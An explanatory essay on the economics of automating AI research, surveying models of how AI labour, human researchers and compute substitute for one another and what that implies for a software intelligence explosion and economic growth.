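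Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model but calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Other models include it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats it as a separate input from cognitive labour and holds it constant while AI labour grows. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a middle case in which σₑ is 1 and compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Ten times as much labour with the same compute would then slightly more than double research effort. Adding labour alone could keep raising research effort without a ceiling, but each gain would take a much larger increase in labour.

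### Experiments that could measure substitution

Writing more than a year after Whitfill and Wu's paper, Cunningham and colleagues call its findings inconclusive and propose three ways for laboratories to get better evidence. The most direct is to give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Ordinary spending data are hard to interpret because the most promising teams tend to get more of both, and random assignment would prevent this. The drawback is that the laboratory would have to deliberately leave some teams short of people or chips.

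A more practical version varies AI labour instead of human labour, since it is much easier to give a team ten times as many AI agents than ten times as many colleagues. This could be a good way to measure σₑ where AI can do most of the work, but it cannot test whether AI can replace researchers, because using AI as a stand-in for them assumes that it can.

The easiest way to estimate how well researchers and compute can make up for a lack of each other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answer about doubling both shows how much progress slows because projects overlap or ideas run out. Comparing the other two answers with that one indicates how well each input substitutes for the other. However, all three answers would be guesses about situations that few managers have experienced.

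Ho and Whitfill also suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, to see how much the budget affects the improvements they find, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second test bears on the disagreement in Whitfill and Wu's results. The all-compute version is closer to the truth if experiments of a fixed size stay informative as frontier models grow, and the frontier-experiment version is closer if useful experiments have to grow too. But checking an algorithm at frontier scale takes a frontier-scale training run, which very few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the matter, partly because researchers would still have to interpret the results with models that may be wrong.

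Most of these proposals concern labour and experiment compute. To measure σ itself, a laboratory would have to vary the amount of AI labour while keeping the researchers, the experiment compute and the AI model the same. The model would have to stay the same because a better one might be able to do new tasks, which would change both α and the apparent value of σ.

The variation would also have to be large. The table uses Tadepalli's formula to show how much research output would rise in a laboratory that has automated half its tasks and starts with equal amounts of AI and human labour.

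| σ | Gain from twice the AI labour | Gain from ten times the AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 14% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 0.83 | 40% | 176% |

Doubling AI labour would barely distinguish an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 from one of 0.83, because research progress is hard to measure to within a few percent. A tenfold increase would make the difference clear.

The timing of a trial also matters, because σ has no effect on output while AI labour is scarce. If the laboratory in the table had started with AI labour worth only a quarter of its staff, doubling it would have raised output from 1.25 to 1.5 whatever the value of σ. A trial at that stage would make AI look like a perfect substitute for researchers, even if σ were close to zero and the gains were about to run out.

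## Whether research can be reorganised to need less human time

Without a measurement of σ, the best evidence available is how research projects work, and whether more AI work could make up for less human work at each step. In the earlier example of a laboratory testing a change to its training method, the researcher's two days of choosing and judging cover four steps: choosing the question, designing the experiment, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Coding and running the experiment come between the second and third steps.

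### One project, step by step

AI work can partly replace human judgement about which questions to study. An AI system can easily propose hundreds of changes to the training method. If a single number measures whether a change worked, such as the compute needed to reach a given test score, the laboratory can try many changes instead of choosing one carefully. If the result is harder to score, such as whether the change makes the model a better research assistant, someone first has to decide what counts as success.

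Proposing more questions can also create more work at later steps. In *AI in Research & Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) compares research to walking along a corridor of closed doors, many of which open onto broom closets. AI can easily suggest promising directions. For example, GNoME, a materials-discovery system from DeepMind, suggested ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. But a promising direction is often only the start of a project, and someone still has to find out whether each material is useful.

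Extra runs can correct some design mistakes but not others. If the researcher forgot that results vary randomly between training runs, the AI system can repeat the experiment twenty times and average the results. If the comparison is unfair, for example because the new method got more tuning than the old one, repeating it twenty times leaves the bias in place and makes the wrong result look more certain.

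Coding is easy to hand over to AI because AI and human work add together. Running an experiment takes hardly any human time, although it may have to wait for compute.

Several AI systems can check one another's reading of research results, which leaves less for a person to read. How much less depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. If three checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, one error in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same errors. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that copies of today's AI models have highly correlated biases and much less variety of thought than a human team of the same size.

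A laboratory could avoid deciding what to do next by following every option at once, but the number of experiments would grow quickly. With three options in each round, five rounds take 363 experiments, whereas a researcher who always chose well would need five.

A single elasticity of substitution (σ) for research as a whole averages over very different cases. Human time is easy to replace where experiments are cheap and an automatic test is reliable, but hard to replace where someone has to decide what the test should be.

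### When one weak step spoils the result

The steps also depend on one another. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, output depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together. Kremer named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's summary that one failed step ruins the whole process, and that making any step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

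Suppose each of the six steps in the project has a quality between 0 and 1, where 1 is flawless, and the quality of the result is the product of the six. If every step scores 0.9, the result scores 0.53. If AI makes five steps flawless but the choice of question scores 0.5, the result scores 0.5. Better AI work also makes better judgement more valuable. Raising the choice of question from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.06 to the result when the other steps score 0.9, and 0.1 when they are flawless.

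Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose the quality of a task equals the number of days a researcher spends on it, and output is the quality of judgement multiplied by the quality of coding. A researcher who divides ten days evenly between the two produces 5 × 5 = 25. An AI system that codes at a quality of only 3 still raises output, because the researcher can spend all ten days on judgement, and 10 × 3 = 30.

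This means one cannot assess automation task by task. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the gain from automating others, and that automation may be worthwhile only if a firm automates several tasks together. Workers' income can also rise while machines take over part of their work. In the illustration, an extra day of researcher time adds about 5 to output before automation, 3 with the mediocre AI coder, and 10 with an AI coder of quality 10.

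The O-ring model supports a human ceiling on research output only because the quality of each step has a maximum. The model multiplies the qualities of the steps, so without a maximum, doubling the quality of one step would always make up for halving the quality of another. That corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, at which there is no ceiling. With a maximum, more work on code that is already correct can't make up for a bad research question. The ceiling is higher if more AI work keeps improving the result in other ways, such as by testing more variants.

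### Research taste

AI is most likely to stay weak at judgement, which AI researchers often call taste. This includes knowing which questions are worth asking, which experiments would be informative and when to give up on an idea.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. Eight guesses are thin evidence, and the figure covers every kind of skill, not just research taste. But if quality matters that much, a laboratory can't easily replace a researcher who has excellent taste with several who have mediocre taste, and the same may be true of AI labour with mediocre taste.

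Fourie (2026) warns in *AI and the Research Team* that if junior researchers learn judgement by carrying out projects, automating that work could leave laboratories with fewer people who have it.

AI systems might also learn taste. Trammell expects they could eventually improve at it much faster than people do. This would raise α rather than σ in Tadepalli's terms.

### Improvements within AI's reach

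AI may also run out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a fast but short robot picking apples, where each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm. The robot clears the low branches but can't reach the high ones, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree.

Let λ be the fraction of apples within the agent's reach. If a laboratory spends xₕ on people and xₐ on agents, and they find apples at rates rₕ and rₐ per unit of spending, the fraction of apples left is

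λe^(−rₕxₕ − rₐxₐ) + (1−λ)e^(−rₕxₕ)

The first term represents the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so the fraction of apples left can't fall below the second term, however much the laboratory spends.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money. Suppose also that rₕ is 1 per million dollars, so a million dollars of human work finds 63 percent of whatever is left. Spending the first $220,000 on agents cuts the fraction left from 100 to 56 percent, while spending it on people would cut it only to 80 percent. After that first $220,000 on agents, another $220,000 would cut the fraction left to 51 percent if spent on agents, or to 45 percent if spent on people.

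The laboratory should therefore spend $220,000 on agents and everything after that on people. Cunningham and Shetty show that the switch comes at

xₐ = (1/rₐ) ln[λ(rₐ−rₕ)/((1−λ)rₕ)]

as long as agents are the better buy at the start. The total budget does not appear in this expression, so people's share of spending rises with the budget. It is 90 percent if the budget is $2.2 million. This resembles the rising human share in Baumol's argument, but it comes from agents exhausting the improvements they can find, not from a fall in the price of AI labour.

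This limit is also stricter than the one strong complementarity imposes. In Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory with 90 percent of its tasks automated can do research ten times as fast, year after year, even when σ is near 0. In the apple-picking model, agents of a given ability produce only one jump. After that, a dollar spent on people removes the same fraction of the remaining apples as before, and another jump requires agents that can reach higher.

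Examples up to spring 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Cunningham and Shetty count four recent improvements that the contest credits partly to AI systems, and the two they describe cut the time by about 1 percent each. Muon, a training method that people devised for the contest, cut it by 21 percent.

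Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm about as much as a professional could in a week, though elsewhere they say a month. Running the agent twice would not double the gain. The estimate is rough and already dated, since newer models should get further, but the point about diminishing returns should hold for longer.

The model leaves out two effects that make AI labour more useful. AI can help people make discoveries that it can't make alone, and each human discovery can create new problems that AI can solve. A new training method, for example, comes with settings that an agent can tune. Agents would then keep contributing, but only as fast as people created new problems for them to work on.

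### Many trials in place of good judgement

A laboratory can sometimes do without good judgement by trying many options. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the training code for a small language model. Cunningham and Shetty report that it tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand. Each trial took about five minutes on one chip, so the failures hardly mattered.

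Bad guesses matter more when experiments are expensive. Suppose a good researcher picks a change that works half the time, and an AI system does so one time in twenty. The AI system would need 14 attempts to match the researcher's chance of success with one. In the earlier example, a trial run cost nine times as much as the researcher's two days. Fourteen runs would therefore cost 126 times as much as those two days, compared with ten times for the researcher and a single run.

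Smaller trials could close the gap. If a run at a hundredth of the size were just as informative, 14 small trials and one full-sized run would cost 10.3 times as much as the researcher's two days, almost the same as the researcher's approach. Many trials can therefore replace human time cheaply only if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates also differ on this point.

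No amount of compute would let a laboratory try every possibility. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Parts of an experiment also have to wait for earlier parts to finish, so buying more chips lets a laboratory run more experiments at once but doesn't shorten any of them.

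The value of judgement depends on whether similar ideas have similar payoffs. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, observes that if every idea's payoff is an independent random draw, AI does not help at all and the ability to test ideas is the limit. Human judgement would not help either, so researchers would not be the limit. If similar ideas do have similar payoffs, someone who understands the pattern can avoid many trials, and so could an AI system that learned the pattern from past results.

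### Research that needs fewer human decisions

A laboratory could also change what it works on. Davidson argues that there may be several routes to much better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments or building better software around existing models. The laboratory needs only one of them to work, so it can pick the route that makes the best use of abundant AI labour. Davidson makes this argument about scarce compute, but it applies equally to scarce researcher time.

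Cunningham and Shetty likewise expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where tests are quick and cheap. They expect agents to do worse at pre-training, the long first stage of training a model, because testing whether a change works at scale is expensive.

Easier research, however, may not answer the question the laboratory cares about. Jones makes a similar point about biology. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, can determine a protein's shape, but helping someone survive cancer requires many more tasks. A laboratory that does only the research AI can do alone saves human time but may get less valuable results. If the apple-picking model is right, the easy directions will also run out first.

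Rearranging the steps of a project may be more promising. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a "chain". In the training-method project, a researcher could say in advance which results would justify which follow-ups. The AI system could then write the code, run an experiment, read the results and start the next one, without stopping for instructions after every experiment.

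Demirer and colleagues also find evidence that AI carries out less of a job when the steps that suit it are scattered among steps that don't. The position of the human-only tasks therefore matters as well as their number, and α does not capture their position.

Fourie models a laboratory whose leader divides a fixed amount of attention among projects that other people or AI carry out. Output is proportional to C^(1−β)X^β, where C is the leader's judgement and X is the amount of execution, meaning work such as coding and running experiments. With β at 0.6, Fourie's benchmark value, a thousand times as much execution gives about 63 times as much output from the same leader. Output can keep growing with execution because Fourie assumes, rather than finds, that the elasticity of substitution between judgement and execution is 1. Within execution, by contrast, the model assumes that some tasks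 may always need a person and that doing more of the other tasks can't make up for them.

### Whether a low elasticity implies an implausible limit

Davidson proposes testing values of σ without new data by calculating the limit on progress that each value implies and judging whether that limit is plausible. The relevant elasticity here is σₑ, between labour and experiment compute. Epoch AI had suggested that compute would soon hold back automated research, citing an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought calculates that, if labour and compute matter equally today, this value would cap AI software progress at about six times its current speed, however many brilliant AI researchers a laboratory had.

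Davidson finds any limit below ten implausible and doubts limits below about 30. With unlimited AI researchers, a laboratory could design much better experiments, make them smaller, stop hopeless ones early and optimise every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of most of these options, so estimates from manufacturing may understate σₑ for AI research. Davidson concludes that σₑ is probably between 0.83 and 1.

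The middle column of the table gives Davidson's limits. The last column applies the same formula to the case Ho and Whitfill considered, in which compute makes up two-thirds of research spending.

| σₑ | Greatest speed-up if compute is half of cost | Greatest speed-up if compute is two-thirds of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
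| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

If compute is two-thirds of cost, a σₑ of 0.83 implies a limit below ten and so no longer meets Davidson's standard. Someone who shares Davidson's intuition about the limit would then have to believe in a higher elasticity. But that intuition comes from reflection and conversations with AI researchers, not from an experiment, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

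A sceptic could also say that the scarce input is experiments close to the size of a frontier training run. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute over the past decade, so the world can run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving. This counts against a hard limit but doesn't rule out a partial one, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for some of the loss.

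The same test gives a less clear answer for researcher time. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's research tasks instantly and as thoroughly as anyone could want, while people do the other half. If research then goes three times as fast as it did without AI, the formula for the human ceiling implies that σ is about 0.37. A tenfold speed-up implies 0.70, and a thirtyfold one 0.80. A threefold limit seems too low for Davidson's imagined researchers because they can do every kind of thinking. It is much more plausible when the AI can't choose questions or judge results.

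Davidson also doubts that a measured elasticity would hold in such extreme cases, because economists often estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an AI laboratory might change the ratio by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that use more of whatever is abundant. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, so σₑ could soon be close to 1.

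Extreme ratios could also make substitution harder. Laboratories will probably make the easiest cuts in human time first. A researcher who spends 16 hours on a project might cut this to eight by reading AI summaries, and to two by looking only at surprising results. A thousandfold cut would leave less than a minute. Under Fourie's formula that remaining time is still useful, but in practice σ might be high for the first few cuts and close to 0 for the last.

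### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) presents a thought experiment about how badly research would suffer with less labour. It describes three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
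| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Mixed, as at current companies | Like the world's 100 best |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would make much less progress but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's amount of labour is so close to the point where adding more stops helping.

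One explanation is that companies have already balanced labour and compute. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much for AI, because the compute used in research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 without either input becoming a hard limit.

In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one commenter objects that the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow in that way. Someone replies that small experiments probably reveal more about larger models than the objection implies, and that AutomatedCorp could settle for training smaller models, so that more of its experiments would be close to full size. The objector agrees that training smaller models is a plausible strategy, but answers that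 researchers could hardly have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, because those systems weren't capable enough to show whether the idea worked.

Another commenter argues that SlowCorp is slow partly because its research methods don't suit its resources. It has 625,000 chips for each researcher, but its methods were developed in companies with far fewer chips per researcher. A company that had always had so little labour would have automated more of its experiments, so the shortage would slow it less. The inferred benefit of extra labour would then be smaller, though the commenter doubts anyone can guess by how much.

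The thought experiment also assumes that AI can do all of the research. Under partial automation, we could not infer σ from even a reliable answer about SlowCorp. Take a laboratory that has automated half its tasks, with as much AI labour as human labour and an output of 2. If it loses 98 percent of its AI labour, researchers go back to doing the automated tasks themselves, and output falls to about 1 whatever the value of σ. If it instead gets 50 times as much AI labour, the AI still can't do the researchers' tasks, so the gain depends on σ. Output stays at 2 when σ is near 0, rises to 3.9 when σ is 0.5, and rises to 9.7 when σ is 0.83.

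## Growth models in which more tasks are automated over time

A laboratory whose AI can do half the research tasks soon gains little from more AI labour, unless σ is high. It gains much more when its AI learns to do another task. When the automated share α can grow, two opposing effects determine the human share of costs. This share rises as AI labour becomes cheaper and more plentiful, as in Baumol's argument, but falls with each newly automated task, because cheaper AI labour replaces human labour in that task.

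### Cheaper AI labour against wider automation

The table applies Tadepalli's formula with σ at 0.5 and researcher time at 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output, X = 100 | Human cost share, X = 100 | Output, X = 1,000 | Human cost share, X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 99% | 4 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 55 | 55% | 93 | 93% |
| 95% | 87 | 22% | 294 | 73% |

Multiplying AI labour by ten raises the human share in every row, while automating more tasks lowers it in every column. With AI labour at 100, going from 50 to 95 percent automation cuts the human share from 99 to 22 percent and raises output from 4 to 87. At 99 percent automation, the human share would be 1 percent and output would be 101.

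To see which force wins, divide spending on researchers by spending on AI labour. According to the formula, this ratio is

[((1−α)/α) × (X/L)^(1−σ)]^(1/σ)

Researcher time L is fixed. When α is close to 1, the α in the denominator hardly changes, so what matters is how fast 1−α shrinks and how fast X grows. The human share rises if

(1−σ) × (growth rate of X) > (rate at which 1−α shrinks)

and falls if the inequality goes the other way. Suppose AI labour doubles every year. If σ is 0.5, the human-only share of tasks has to halve every two years just to keep the human cost share constant. If σ is near 0, it has to halve every year, and if σ is 0.83, about every six years. The rule gives the same answer if we replace the growth rate of X with the rate at which AI labour gets cheaper relative to researchers. When α is well below 1, automation has a stronger effect, and the right-hand side has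 to be divided by α.

The human ceiling on research output rises as the human-only share shrinks. If σ is 0.5 and that share halves every two years, the ceiling doubles every year. If AI labour grows faster than the ceiling, then in the long run the human cost share approaches 100 percent and output also doubles every year. If AI labour grows more slowly, say by doubling every two years, the human cost share approaches zero and output grows only as fast as AI labour. Research can therefore keep speeding up even when the human cost share is close to 100 percent, as long as AI keeps taking over tasks.

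### Why the two forces can balance

Aghion and colleagues studied this race for a whole economy, with capital in place of AI labour. They wanted to explain why the growth rate and capital's share of income were both fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, even though automation continued throughout. In an earlier model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which σ is effectively 1, every newly automated task raises both.

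Capital's share of income can stay level even as machines do more of the work. One explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1. In their model, as machines take over farming and manufacturing, the products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, which can keep capital's share from rising.

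In the main case, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and the economy invests a constant fraction of its output. Growth settles at 2 percent a year in the simulation. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about a third. The fraction of tasks done by people approaches zero, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income.

The two forces balance in this model because investment comes out of output. Capital cannot grow faster than output for long, and the remaining human tasks limit output. Capital therefore ends up growing at the rate that keeps capital's and labor's shares constant, unless automation is so fast that capital's share approaches 100 percent.

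AI labour in a laboratory has no comparable tie to research output. A company can multiply its AI labour by spending investors' money on chips or by making its models cheaper to run, so the human share of its costs could keep rising or keep falling.

The steady case also assumes that machines never get better at the tasks they already do. If they do improve, capital's share stays constant only if the automated share rises at exactly the right pace. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation of this case, growth accelerates for 150 years while capital's share does not change. A stable human share in a laboratory would therefore not show that its research was growing at a stable rate.

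In a third simulation, thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years without any. This can produce a high capital share together with slow growth, which resembles the recent American experience. The outcomes vary widely because the pace of automation is an assumption in all three simulations. Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't yet know enough to derive it.

### Automating the search for ideas

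The version of the model for research replaces goods with ideas. If A is the stock of ideas and R is research output, new ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = A^φ × R

The parameter φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means they help, while a negative φ means good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

A single burst of automation speeds up discovery at first, but if φ is below 1 the growth rate of ideas eventually returns to its old level. Continuing automation has a lasting effect. If machines take over a constant fraction h of the remaining human tasks each year, and the number of researchers grows at the rate n, the long-run growth rate of ideas is

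(h/(1−σ) + n)/(1−φ)

The first term in the brackets is the rate at which the human ceiling rises. Suppose the number of researchers is constant, σ is 0.5, φ is −2 and machines take over 5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The ceiling then rises by about 10 percent a year and the stock of ideas grows by about 3.3 percent a year, indefinitely. Growth continues because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect on research as hiring more people.

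This avoids the slowdown in Baumol's 1967 model, in which work never leaves the stagnant sector. But it requires automation to continue at a constant proportional rate, even for the hardest tasks. If the last 5 percent of tasks are much harder to automate than the first 95, h falls and so does the growth of ideas.

Aghion and colleagues also describe two ways growth could explode. If machines can do every task in making goods, continued technical progress makes the growth rate rise without limit, though it remains finite at any given time. If machines can do every research task and φ is positive, output becomes infinite by a certain date.

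When σ is below 1, both outcomes require machines to do all the tasks, since a fixed set of human tasks would keep output below a ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. Suppose machines do half the tasks in both goods production and research, and φ is 0.5. Output then becomes infinite in finite time if 1 percent more ideas raises the output of goods by more than half a percent. Trammell found a mistake in the published proof, acknowledged in an annotated copy of the chapter, and supplied a correct proof of the result.

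Even with full automation, physical limits on some inputs might still constrain growth. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and cannot improve much further. If both are essential, the slow improvement in power plants limits growth more than the rapid improvement in computers raises it.

Another obstacle arises if each innovation takes two steps and people still have to do the second. When machines speed up the first step, the next innovation displaces the current one sooner. Firms then earn less from paying people to do the second step, and they would stop doing so if the delay between innovations fell to zero. This obstacle depends on competition between successive products, so it would matter less to a company that replaces its own models.

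### How many research tasks AI has to take over

Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who developed this model with Philippe Aghion, have since extended it in different ways. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much progress a research budget can buy. His model fixes a laboratory's budget, which the laboratory can divide between people and machines at given prices, whereas Tadepalli's formula fixes the number of researchers. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, and they can be much better at some tasks than at others.

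The human cost share in this model is

1/(1 + (α/(1−α)) × C^−(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that any kind of machine does, and C is the cost advantage of machines. C measures how many times as much work a dollar buys from machines as it would from people, averaged over the machines' tasks. If C is 1, the human cost share equals the human share of tasks. As machines get cheaper or better, the human cost share rises above the human share of tasks.

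Labour accounts for about two-thirds of R&D spending in American and international statistics. If machines do half the tasks and σ is 0.5, a human share of two-thirds implies that C is 4. Benjamin Jones uses these values to calculate how much faster research could go for the same money.

| Change | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at all the tasks they already do | 2.25 |
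| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of those tasks, and other machines do not improve | 1.44 |
| Machines take over all the human tasks but are no better on average than today's | 2.25 |
| AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, and all machines become infinitely productive | 4 |
| AI takes over 90 percent of the human tasks, and all machines become infinitely productive | 225 |

In this model, AI can speed research up tenfold only if it takes over at least about half of the tasks that people do now, however good it is. This limit would apply even to the millions of AIs in the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined. If AI takes over 60 percent of the tasks, the average productivity of machines has to rise about a hundredfold to reach a tenfold speed-up. If it takes over 80 percent, a tenfold rise is enough.

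These limits are only as reliable as the value used for σ. Benjamin Jones supports 0.5 with a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimate for the median field was close to 0.5. This evidence is closer to research than figures for factories are, but it covers only teams of people, so it does not show how well AI work on one task can make up for a lack of human work on another.

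He also points out that inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, while a computer does it in about a minute. Economics has not advanced nearly as fast, which suggests that other tasks hold it back. The example counts against a σ of 1 or more, but it can't distinguish 0.5 from 0.8, because a huge improvement in a small part of the work has a limited effect at either value.

The results also depend on the field. Benjamin Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics or software design far more than particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work. AI research has elements of both, since it is largely thinking and coding but also needs compute for experiments.

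He adds that the economy as a whole faces a second bottleneck, because fast progress in one field raises total productivity only a little if other essential fields lag behind. Economic growth could therefore be slow even if AI research itself speeds up enormously.

### What past automation implies for the next decades

Benjamin Jones leaves open how fast AI will take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti try to infer the pace from history. By their estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share of income in those years was 35, 33, 33 and 42 percent. From 1950 to 2000, therefore, the spread of machines to new tasks and the falling cost of machine work had roughly offsetting effects on capital's share.

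Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster in the tasks machines did than in the tasks people did. They also find that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. The same should hold in a laboratory, where an AI system that only matches a researcher's cost on a task saves almost nothing at first but can save a great deal after a few years of falling prices.

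The historical estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. If the true rate of automation was half the language model's estimate, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimated share of productivity growth that would have been lost if automation had stopped in 1950 rises with σ, from 57 percent at a σ of 0.1 to 87 percent at 0.3 and 134 percent at 0.5, where productivity would have fallen.

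To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti build a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting growth leads to more ideas. They keep σ at 0.3, the average in a survey of estimates for capital and labour. They consider such estimates upper bounds because the estimates include the effect of automating new tasks. They calibrate the model in two ways, with machines throughout the economy improving either as they have in private business or as they have in the computer industry.

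| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with the old trend | 13% higher | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

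In the private-business calibration, the results look the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3 percent, or approach full automation without reaching it. In the computer-industry calibration, the results visibly differ within a few decades.

Whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When full automation is approached but never reached, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. A rough formula for it is

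Φ ≈ (growth of people's productivity + h/(1−σ))/(initial growth of total output)

where h is again the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With h at 1.7 percent, as in private business, people's productivity growing by 0.5 percent a year and output by 3 percent, Φ is about 1. The full calculation gives 0.95, just below the threshold. Growth would then eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but it would take so long to get there that incomes would barely depart from their old trend for decades. With h at 4 percent, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2.

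The private-business case is so close to the threshold that a modest change in σ could move it above. With σ at 0.5 and nothing else changed, the rough formula gives a Φ of 1.3. The paper's conclusion that growth will accelerate slowly therefore depends on a parameter that nobody has measured for AI, although a Φ slightly above 1 would still allow a long delay.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by Charles Jones, argues that the large gains from automation arrive late because they come only after the vast majority of weak links have been removed. The dangers may arrive earlier, since someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. For example, an AI system that excels only at software could help a criminal hack the financial system.

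The forecasts don't apply well to AI research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas are produced from the same goods as everything else, so research is automated at the same pace as the whole economy. An AI laboratory could be far more automated than that, because its work happens on computers and its staff know how to build AI systems.

Critics also dispute how fast the economy itself will grow. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because the blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. They disagree about how fast the human-only share will shrink. Past data can't settle this if AI spreads to new tasks faster than earlier machines did, but the 30 percent figure is a personal forecast, not the result of a competing calibration.

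### Whether automation wins in the end

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a more formal reason to doubt that human tasks will keep their high share of cost. In their model, doing a task generates data, and machines get better at the task as those data accumulate. When σ is below 1, machines eventually take over almost every task, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

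The proof works by contradiction. Suppose automation stopped permanently at, say, 80 percent of tasks. Machines would keep improving at those tasks, so by Baumol's argument machine time would become ever cheaper relative to human time. People would keep doing the other tasks, and the data from their work would make machines better at those too. Eventually a machine could do the next task more cheaply than a person, so automation could not have stopped at 80 percent.

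In the long run, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks at the same rate as machine productivity grows. By the rule for the human share, the Baumol effect is only 1−σ times as strong as this shrinkage, so capital's share rises for any σ between 0 and 1.

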